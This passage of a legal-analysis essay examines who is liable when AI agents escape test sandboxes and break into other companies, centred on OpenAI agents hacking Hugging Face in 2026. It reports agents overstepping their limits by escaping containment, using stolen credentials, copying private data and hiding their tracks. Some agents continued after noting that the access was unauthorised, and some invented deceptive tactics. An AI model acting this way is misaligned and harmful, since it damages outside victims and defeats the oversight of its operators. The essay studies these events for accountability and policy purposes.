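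The appeals court lifted that order, mainly because of how the Assistant works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user asks the Assistant for something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's own computer loads the page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
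4. Those servers send back instructions, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court relied on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, in which "access" means entering a computer system or part of one. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

The court also rejected the idea that the Assistant itself accesses anything. The judges wrote that, however advanced it is, it is “a tool, not a person for statutory purposes”, as quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They pointed to a definition of "whoever" elsewhere in the criminal code that lists individuals and various kinds of company. The CFAA has its own definition of "person", which ends with "legal or other entity". Someone might argue that those words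 cover an AI agent, but this court is unlikely to agree.

The judges were also cautious because of the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA means the same thing in a lawsuit as in a prosecution, so a broad reading that helped Amazon might also have made it a crime to use an agent to buy toilet paper. A court that reasons this way probably won't stretch "intentionally" to cover a lab that was trying to contain its agents.

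But the ruling doesn't settle whether a break-in nobody asked for is a crime. A user had asked the Assistant to go to Amazon, so the court could treat that user as the one accessing the site. Nobody outside OpenAI had asked its agents for anything, and they ran on OpenAI's own systems. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the one using it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might have been different if Perplexity had controlled its agent more closely or its servers had contacted Amazon's directly. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that the court left open what happens when agents have greater autonomy. OpenAI therefore looks more exposed on the question of access than Perplexity did.

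The ruling gives no guidance on intention, which the court didn't have to decide. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges also didn't reach the question of authorisation. They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The case continues in the lower court.

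### The executive order, and who has faced charges

President Trump signed an order on AI and security on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. It was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud when people use AI to break into computers or damage them illegally. One example in the order is the use of AI agents to get data unlawfully for a later crime.

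The order didn't make it a crime for an AI system to break in unasked if it wasn't one already. A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first, but only Congress can create a federal crime, and the order applies to people who access computers "illegally". Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect in thinking that it helps to expose companies to liability that didn't exist a few months earlier. The order may still make prosecutors more willing to investigate borderline cases.

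No criminal charges against OpenAI or Anthropic over these break-ins appear to have become public by early December 2026. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that CFAA violations are unlikely. It quotes a TechCrunch article suggesting that prosecutors might have changed their minds if the attack had hit critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and done more tangible harm, or if a Chinese company had been responsible. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should consider critical infrastructure and national security. But a company's nationality doesn't change the elements of the offence, so a Chinese lab should have the same defence on the same facts.

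Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research. This exception covers accessing a computer solely to test or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, so OpenAI would struggle to use the exception by arguing that measuring a model's hacking ability is security research. Its better defence is still that it didn't mean to access Hugging Face.

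There are few precedents for charging anyone over what an autonomous machine did. Voss mentions a 2015 Swiss art project in which a program bought random goods on illegal online markets, including ten ecstasy pills. Police seized the program, then dropped the case and returned everything except the drugs. In another case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, who was there to take over if needed, admitted endangerment and was sentenced to probation. Uber faced no charges, although investigators found that it had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors in that case could charge the person behind the wheel. The nearest equivalents at OpenAI are the staff who let the test continue in June, and nothing public suggests that they knew of any outside victim.

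State authorities have been more active than federal prosecutors. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In November California filed a civil suit alleging that OpenAI had lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026).

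### Would British law be any different?

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 gives much the same result. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person doesn't have to intend to access a particular computer, so Morris couldn't have defended himself by saying that the worm chose the targets. But OpenAI's staff didn't intend to access anyone else's computers. Mishcon de Reya therefore sees a possible gap in the law, and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm.

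Section 3 does include recklessness. It covers someone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer while reckless about whether the act will impair the computer's operation, block access to data or make the data unreliable. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two under section 1. But the person must know that the act is unauthorised so, like version (B) of the American offence, section 3 doesn't cover someone who is only reckless about breaking in. It also fits poorly when an agent only copies data.

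In the British test in the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet with its cyber safeguards off. That makes it easier than in OpenAI's case to argue that the testers took a conscious risk with other people's computers, but it isn't evidence that they wanted the model to break into any of them or knew that it was doing so.

### When the hacker is a state

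With state hackers, by contrast, the intention is usually obvious, but the defendants are hard to bring to court. A government won't normally hand over its intelligence officers, and a foreign state is generally immune from prosecution in another country's courts. US prosecutors sometimes charge foreign officers, which names them publicly and makes travel risky for them, but few stand trial. The CFAA also exempts lawfully authorised work by US intelligence agencies, so an American agency could hack a foreign lab without violating the Act.

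States can still be responsible to each other under international law. A state is responsible for an act that breaks one of its international obligations and is *attributable* to it, meaning that the law treats the act as the state's own. Under the generally accepted rules, which the UN's International Law Commission published in 2001, whatever a state's agencies do in their official role is attributable to the state, even if they exceed their instructions. A private group's acts are attributable if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the acts as its own. Encouragement or shared interests aren't enough. The Changsha group collected military material that matched a state's priorities, but its acts would be attributable to China only if it had a much closer link to the Chinese government.

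How independently the software acts makes little difference to a state's responsibility. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, point out that Stuxnet needed human help to get into the Iranian facility but then manipulated data without live instructions from its makers. A state that released such a program could hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that the program acted on its own. State responsibility also generally doesn't depend on intention, unless the particular rule requires it. If a military agency's AI agent broke out of a test and shut down a foreign hospital, the state might be responsible even if nobody at the agency had committed a crime.

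The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so Claude's actions in the institute's test are easier to attribute to a state than anything OpenAI's agents did. Whether those actions breached international law would also depend on what Claude did and where.

No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime, and governments disagree about whether copying data from a foreign network violates the other country's sovereignty. A state that stole an American lab's model weights would commit a crime under American law but might not break any clear international rule. If it damaged the lab's data centre instead, it would probably violate both American and international law, and the United States could demand compensation or respond with proportionate measures.

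## Can the victims or a regulator hold the company liable?

A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face, but a victim can sue for negligence without proving intent. The victim has to show that the company was more likely than not careless, which is much easier than proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

### The four steps of a negligence claim

The victim has to prove that the company owed it a *duty* of care and *breached* that duty, that the breach *caused* harm, and that the harm is a *loss* the law compensates.

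A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone's conduct could physically injure other people. It's harder to establish for this break-in, because Hugging Face mainly lost time and money, and American courts are reluctant to make companies protect strangers from purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak forced residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the leak hadn't damaged the businesses' property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents did damage its property by changing source code and taking over servers that it had to rebuild, but it's unclear whether a court would agree.

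A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its position. Judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A reasonable company takes a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Anthropic's first review found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. If each had cost the victim $100,000 (an invented figure), the total harm would be $600,000, or a little over $4 a run. Checking beforehand that the sandboxes were offline would have cost far less. But Anthropic didn't know the break-in rate in advance, and a court would ask what the company should have known at the time.

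OpenAI knew more, because its own staff had helped publish an experiment in May in which safety filters blocked every attack. It ran its July test without those filters. Laurie Voss, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, expects anyone arguing negligence to point to this. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which would be strong evidence of carelessness if documents prove it. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its answers to his questions revealed "improper sandboxing".

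OpenAI's best defence is that removing the filters is standard industry practice and necessary to find out the most a model can do. It also had rules against this behaviour, training to enforce them and a sandbox. As Voss points out, the failure of these measures doesn't mean OpenAI didn't try.

Following standard practice helps a defendant, but the defendant can still be liable. In a 1932 case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be careless. The case against later labs has also grown stronger, since Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

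The defence is convincing about the filters but much less so about the rest of the test. A company that removes filters for a test should make sure the system is contained in other ways. The defence doesn't explain why the sandbox had an indirect route to the internet, or why staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

Causation should be easier to prove, because the break-in wouldn't have happened with a properly isolated sandbox. OpenAI might argue that the agents' own choices broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the harm. A person's free and deliberate act sometimes does that, but an AI agent isn't a person. Even a human burglar doesn't break the chain if the defendant should have guarded against burglary.

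OpenAI could also blame Hugging Face for giving one account such broad permissions. In California, this would reduce the compensation but not defeat the claim. A victim who was 20% at fault for a $1 million loss would get $800,000.

Hugging Face's losses came from rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring outside investigators. The agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Those customers could try to sue too, but would probably need to show harm beyond the access itself.

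### Why an agent isn't treated like an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, a company answers for wrongs that its employees commit as part of their work, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the company itself was careless.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that vicarious liability doesn't apply because an AI model is neither a person nor an employee. The doctrine holds an employer liable for a legal wrong committed by a worker, but software can't commit a legal wrong.

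Voss reports that Weil uses the analogy of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, though by means it had forbidden. If the rule covered AI agents, OpenAI would probably be liable.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose attributing an AI system's acts to the humans behind it without making the system a legal person. Voss agrees but says the necessary law doesn't exist. Such a law would also have to settle who counts as the employer when one company builds a model, another sets up the test and a third runs it.

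### Is the agent a defective product?

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The defect may be in the design or in how a particular item was made, or it may be a missing warning. Both buyers and bystanders can sue.

People already bring product liability claims against AI companies. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, Doe (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn. But that case is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers to the public. Product liability generally covers products a company has put on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but OpenAI tested a version with the safeguards off, which it did not sell.

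The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* notes that courts haven't settled whether an autonomous agent is a product. Even if it is, product liability mostly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, so Hugging Face would face the same problem with financial losses as in a negligence claim. Product liability would fit better if a customer's agent broke into another company while doing the customer's bookkeeping.

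### Should labs pay even if they were careful?

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. In most of the United States, the law is stricter, and the owner has to pay for injuries the tiger causes even if the cage was securely locked.

This is strict liability, and courts also apply it to some activities that stay very dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. A victim would no longer have to prove what a reasonable lab would have done, which is difficult when most of the evidence is inside the lab. The lab would also have a reason to take precautions that no judge would think of requiring.

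Weil would also make developers carry insurance as soon as they start using a model internally. Most AI regulation applies only once a company launches a product, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Insurers could inspect a lab's sandboxes and charge careless labs more.

One objection to strict liability is that it is meant for dangers that care can't remove, and reasonable care might have prevented the incidents so far. This is a good reason to think negligence law could handle the 2026 cases, but the objection is weaker for future models that might escape a well-built sandbox.

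“Frontier AI development” is also a very broad category, since it could include training a model to translate letters, which is not much like blasting. A narrower rule could cover only tests of hacking agents with their safeguards off. That rule would still apply to nonprofits and government institutes that run such tests, and some of them might stop testing.

Strict liability could also give labs more reason to hide incidents, because admitting to one would automatically mean paying for it. Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. The rule would therefore need to come with a duty to report and heavy penalties for hiding an incident.

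Insurers would have trouble setting prices from a handful of break-ins, and the largest risks may be uninsurable. In a November 2026 filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Ordinary break-ins could still be insurable. American nuclear power plants, which have a similar problem, carry a fixed amount of private insurance, backed by a fund that all the operators pay into.

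Strict liability for AI is a proposal for now. A court could adopt it without waiting for a legislature, but none appears to have done so.

### Suing under the hacking laws

Under the CFAA, victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. A victim usually needs at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up would easily exceed. But the victim still has to show a violation of the Act, including intentional access.

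Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) raises the possibility of *willful blindness*, where a court treats someone as knowing a fact because they deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court has required proof that the defendant believed the fact was very likely true and took deliberate steps not to find out. Nothing public shows that OpenAI's staff suspected an attack on an outside company and chose not to look.

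Alston & Bird also took encouragement from the district court's order against Perplexity, which applied the CFAA to an AI agent without treating the agent's autonomy as a gap in the law. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order five days after the firm published its advice.

California's computer-crime law looks slightly more promising. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or *causes* it to be accessed, so the company doesn't have to access the computer itself, though it still has to act knowingly.

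#### What AB 316 changes

A California law known as AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a company that “developed, modified, or used” an AI system can't defend itself in a lawsuit by saying that the system “autonomously caused the harm” (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't make the company liable. The victim still has to prove every part of the claim, and the company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. The law applies only to civil cases and sets no rule for dividing damages between a developer and a user.

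AB 316 also doesn't remove the need to prove a state of mind where a law requires one. OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents did it, but if a law requires knowledge, it can still say that it didn't know. AB 316 therefore helps a victim most in a negligence claim, which doesn't require knowledge.

### Who has taken action so far

Hugging Face has the best claim but has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The lack of malice wouldn't bar a negligence claim. Weil points out that the usual practical obstacles to suing are missing too, since OpenAI identified itself, publicly described its decision to reduce the safeguards and can afford to pay. Hugging Face could still change its mind, because the CFAA generally gives victims two years to sue.

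The main cases have therefore come from people whose computers the agents didn't break into.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Against whom | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | OpenAI | A court order against further unauthorised access |
| October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Documents, and testimony from Anthropic executives |
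| 12 November | Public Citizen and three other groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | A court order to stop the companies' most dangerous AI development |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Court orders, penalties and repayment |

By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the merits of any of the three lawsuits, and the FTC had not announced charges.

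All three lawsuits use California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private groups can use it to get court orders but not compensation, and they must show that they lost money or property themselves. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending wasn't just for the lawsuit.

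LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in with actual knowledge or willful blindness, which will be hard to prove. Its claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair doesn't depend on that allegation. OpenAI calls the suit “completely without merit”.

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is also one of the lawyers in the Public Citizen case. That complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and asks for much more. A judge may well hesitate to halt an industry under a law about business practices, but could order something narrower, such as offline testing.

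California's attorney general doesn't have to show that the state lost money. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and it calls the testing a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. OpenAI will probably argue that it has since fixed the problem. The state answers that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details from investigators.

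The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each Californian whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either penalty.

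Other states are at an earlier stage. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) threatened OpenAI with “decisive action”, and Alabama and Delaware have sent subpoenas. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, so those suits shouldn't be counted as hacking cases.

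The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency has sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The marketing documents matter because a company that exaggerated its safeguards may have deceived customers, regardless of who was responsible for the hacking. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can get an order that makes later violations expensive.

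Anthropic told investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that the company has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Companies list risks for investors partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings aren't admissions of fault. A victim's lawyer could still quote them if Anthropic argued that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

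## Is AI hacking a matter of human responsibility or a special case?

AI agents broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to. People who hold the *human-responsibility view* think companies should still answer for what their agents do, just as they answer for their other conduct. Those who hold the *special-case view* think break-ins nobody ordered need legal rules of their own.

### Three separate questions

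Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one:

- Who should answer for the break-in?
- Does existing law already make them answer?
- Did the break-in happen because of the model, or because of how people handled it?

Paul Ohm holds OpenAI fully responsible and still wants new law. At the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he listed existing laws that might apply to AI companies, including state negligence law and the bans on unfair or deceptive practices. But he expects "a lot of confusing case law" without a clearer statute, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He also urged Congress to consider strict liability for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

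People who agree about who should answer can also disagree about the law. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said that if a recklessly made AI product crashes a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). He and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to that effect (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The White House also wants companies to face lawsuits but would rather not add new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

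Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* describes the technical cause as more a systems problem than an alignment problem, meaning that the computers and procedures around the model failed more than its training did. There is good evidence for both causes. OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get, so their setup mattered a great deal. But a few agents refused to join the attack while hundreds of others took part, so a way out of the sandbox didn't by itself make an agent attack anyone. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that OpenAI changed its infrastructure, testing and monitoring partly to improve the alignment of future models, so the company seems to accept both explanations.

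The cause matters for deciding what to fix, but it hardly affects who should answer in this case, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the test. Responsibility depends more on the cause when companies divide the work. In Anthropic's test incidents, Anthropic had trained Claude, and the testing company Irregular had built the environment that someone misconfigured.

### The argument for human responsibility

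The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People at the company built the agent, gave it a task, and decided where it would run and who would watch it.
2. They knew, or should have known, that it might get out and break into someone else's computers.
3. They could have prevented this at a reasonable cost.
4. People who carelessly expose others to a risk should answer for the harm.
5. The agent can't answer in their place, because it has no money, legal duties or standing of its own.

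So the company, and perhaps some of its staff, should answer for the break-in.

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, focuses on what OpenAI did. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), she argues that the company disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed another company to harm. She objects that OpenAI still presented the incident as a sign of how capable its models were, so that the "apology doubles as an advertisement". She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own products.

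Klonick worries most that this story leads to the wrong rules. A kill switch is the obvious remedy if the problem is a machine that is too powerful, and two members of Congress proposed one the day after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI could already stop its own test. Its staff decided not to on 27 June, and in July they didn't realise they needed to. Klonick would instead require companies to report incidents, let independent auditors examine their containment, meet security standards for internal tests and pay for harm to outsiders. She also warns that bad rules, like the ones behind cookie notices on websites, are hard to get rid of.

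She was writing roughly a month before the detailed reports came out. They support what she says about the warnings OpenAI missed, but her conclusion that "someone left the door open" is too simple, because the agents first got out through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Her conclusion fits better by July, when OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet and had still left the internal software service online. Her argument against kill switches holds in both cases.

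### What Ohm's test shows

Ohm's test of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" is a good argument against treating the break-in as a mere technical fault. The agents used stolen credentials, copied private data and tried to hide what they had done, and the victim had to clean up just as if people had done it.

But the test can't show that OpenAI is guilty, because it adds the missing intent. Replacing "AI agent" with "machine" isn't neutral either, since it makes the same report read like the account of an industrial accident, with a long chapter on the factory's poor safety.

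Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, makes a closer comparison in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She says a researcher who built a worm and kept it in a poor sandbox would be in a lot of trouble if it got out and infected the internet.

This comparison reflects the real state of mind of the people involved, since the researcher was careless but didn't want to infect anyone. Khlaaf doesn't mention that the researcher would have much the same defence as OpenAI under the main US hacking law, because the law requires intentional access. The gap in the law therefore already existed for any program that escapes by accident, not just AI, but it matters more now because AI agents can do so much once they are out.

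### Does the wording matter?

After the detailed reports appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read post that described the agents as a series of civilisations. He wrote that they formed a "conspiracy" and that some "sacrificed" themselves for the rest. Olson (2026) replies in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that there is no evidence the agents felt loyalty or understood death, and that such language makes it easy to forget OpenAI's failures. Dooms, a professor in Brussels, thinks OpenAI encouraged this way of talking. Khlaaf calls it convenient for OpenAI because it can make the company seem blameless and its product unstoppable.

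Patel answered that some behaviour is hard to make sense of without words like "intention" and "motivation". He has a point, because saying that the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked helps explain why they went after Hugging Face and not a bank. Attributing a motive to the agents doesn't excuse OpenAI, just as a dog's wanting the neighbour's hens doesn't excuse its owner.

Descriptions of AI hacking become a problem when they attribute feelings to the AI without evidence or leave out the company. "The agents escaped" is true, but if the report says "the agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had connected to an online service," which is also true, readers know whom to ask about it.

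The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, where he describes an agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He warns that the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. His warning is fair, especially as Khlaaf says the outside researchers had the agents' reasoning and messages but not the system logs. But Hugging Face's own records show what the agents did there, whatever produced it.

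Newport wants strict liability standards for companies that run such systems. Yet even he writes that OpenAI built a system "which committed a felony". If an agent is just a program in a loop, it can't commit a felony, and someone still has to show that a person or company committed one.

### The argument for a special case

People who want special rules can make an argument of their own:

1. The main hacking laws punish people who meant to break in.
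2. When an agent breaks in unasked, nobody meant to.
3. The carelessness behind it may be spread over so many people and companies that nobody's share looks serious.
4. As agents become more capable, they will find routes that even a careful company couldn't foresee.

So unless the law changes, more and more victims will suffer real harm with nobody who has to answer for it.

The first two premises are the strongest, and they hold for the Hugging Face break-in. But they support new rules only for criminal law, since a victim who sues for negligence doesn't need to prove intent.

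Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, illustrate the problem of many hands with a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user asked for nothing illegal. The developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Nobody can sue the agents, since they aren't legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang write that the system's autonomy becomes a "shield" for everyone involved. *Acting with AI* (2026) also asks whether the user, the developer or the system is the one acting.

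This problem is real, but the Hugging Face break-in is a poor example of it, because most of the people involved worked for OpenAI and the law can treat a company as one defendant. Courts have sometimes also added together what different employees knew, as an appeals court did in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. One OpenAI team knew in May that agents had reached the internet, and other staff knew in June that agents were moving through the company's network. Together they knew a lot about the danger, even if no single person did. That could help prove recklessness, but it can't prove intent, because combining what employees knew doesn't create a purpose that none of them had.

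The fourth premise depends on what a company has to foresee. Negligence law generally requires it to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Nobody at OpenAI could have named the flaw that let the agents out in May, but the company was testing whether its agents could exploit flaws, so it could foresee that they might exploit one in the sandbox.

Agents sometimes surprise people in other ways. According to Casar, the UK AI Security Institute saw agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol take two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. The task required neither action, so a company that predicts its agent's behaviour only from the assigned goal would not foresee them. Once such cases are public, though, other companies have less excuse for failing to anticipate similar behaviour.

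Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, make this point with two of their own experiments. In one, agents kept pursuing their goal as one approach after another failed. In the other, agents with broad instructions to negotiate devised deceptive tactics nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay concede that these controlled tests don't represent all AI systems. They think such evidence makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance, so it weakens the special-case argument as well as illustrating it.

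### Punishing the AI itself

If no human is guilty, one option is to punish the AI. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has argued that courts should be able to convict an AI system that meets every element of an offence. Courts already convict corporations, which also have no minds. Ying Hu would limit AI convictions to robots that make significant moral decisions, can communicate them to humans, and may act without immediate supervision.

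In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) take these proposals seriously before rejecting them. They consider the strongest case for punishment, which they call *Hard AI Crimes*, where a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person has acted with criminal guilt. Punishment might mean publicly condemning the system, reprogramming it or switching it off. They suggest this could deter others, presumably because developers don't want to lose valuable systems, and could officially recognise that the victim was wronged.

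They also answer the objection that a machine has no guilty mind. The law could attribute a responsible person's state of mind to it, as it does with corporations. It could also create offences that require no guilty mind, or define what counts as intent in an AI system. So they don't think the idea is incoherent.

Abbott and Sarch reject treating AI systems as criminals because it could blur what guilt means and weaken the force of a conviction. The punishment could also harm innocent people who own or rely on the system. And once the law treats AI systems as subjects that can commit crimes, people may start to argue that these systems should have rights. Abbott and Sarch think modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would bring most of the benefits without these problems.

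The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in supports them. OpenAI stopped running the research model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights, which is about as severe a penalty as a court could have given it. That removed one dangerous model but didn't compensate Hugging Face or make anyone explain why the test had continued in June. Undark (2026) adds that an AI agent can simulate regret but can't truly bear a punishment or repair the damage, and that treating it as a moral person tempts people to hand over their own responsibility.

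### Treating the agent's acts as the company's

Gervais and Nay's less drastic proposal is to attribute an agent's acts to the people or company behind it. They deny that an AI system is a legal person, and they treat attribution as a separate question from legal personhood and from how governments should regulate such systems.

The law already attributes acts in this way when software makes contracts. When a company's software accepts an order, the company has a binding contract even if no employee saw the order. The company showed the necessary intent by choosing to use the software to make deals. Mukherjee and Chang describe a much older precedent in Roman law. Enslaved people weren't legal persons, but a master who let one manage a fund was liable for the resulting debts, sometimes only up to the value of the fund.

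An employer who gives an employee more discretion normally takes on more risk. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to AI agents, so a company couldn't avoid responsibility for an agent by saying that the agent made its own decisions.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, suggests deciding whose agent an AI system is by asking whose errand it was running. Wu was writing about shopping agents, where the answer is usually the customer. In the Hugging Face case, the answer would be OpenAI, because no customer was involved and the agents were trying to do well on OpenAI's test.

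Mukherjee and Chang offer a method for tracing fault, which they call *Operational Agency*. A court would look at three observable features of the AI system, each as a stand-in for something it would normally look for in a person:

| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | Evidence from the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| How it pursues goals | Intent | OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents |
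| How it predicts consequences | Foresight | Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, then continued |
| What safety measures surround it | Standard of care | OpenAI had turned off its filters and wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning |

The court would then map who influenced what, and use the map to divide the blame among developers, testers and users. Here, most of the lines on the map would lead to OpenAI, with perhaps a few to the makers of the flawed software. The method would be more useful for the market report, where the developer and the user are different people.

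Both proposals would make it easier for a victim to sue, but neither solves the problem in criminal law, where a stand-in for intent isn't enough. A court can't send someone to prison because a program pursued its goal persistently. Gervais and Nay, who defend human responsibility, accept this and would focus on whether people deployed the agent recklessly. They also suggest that legislatures could make it a new offence to create certain unjustifiable risks, even if no harm follows.

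### A careful lab whose agent still escapes

A lab could isolate its test machines, check every connection, watch its agents live and act on every warning, and an agent could still get out through a flaw that nobody has seen before. Even if the lab stopped it within minutes and called the victim, the agent might already have shut down part of a hospital's network. None of the 2026 break-ins clearly fits this description, but a future one might.

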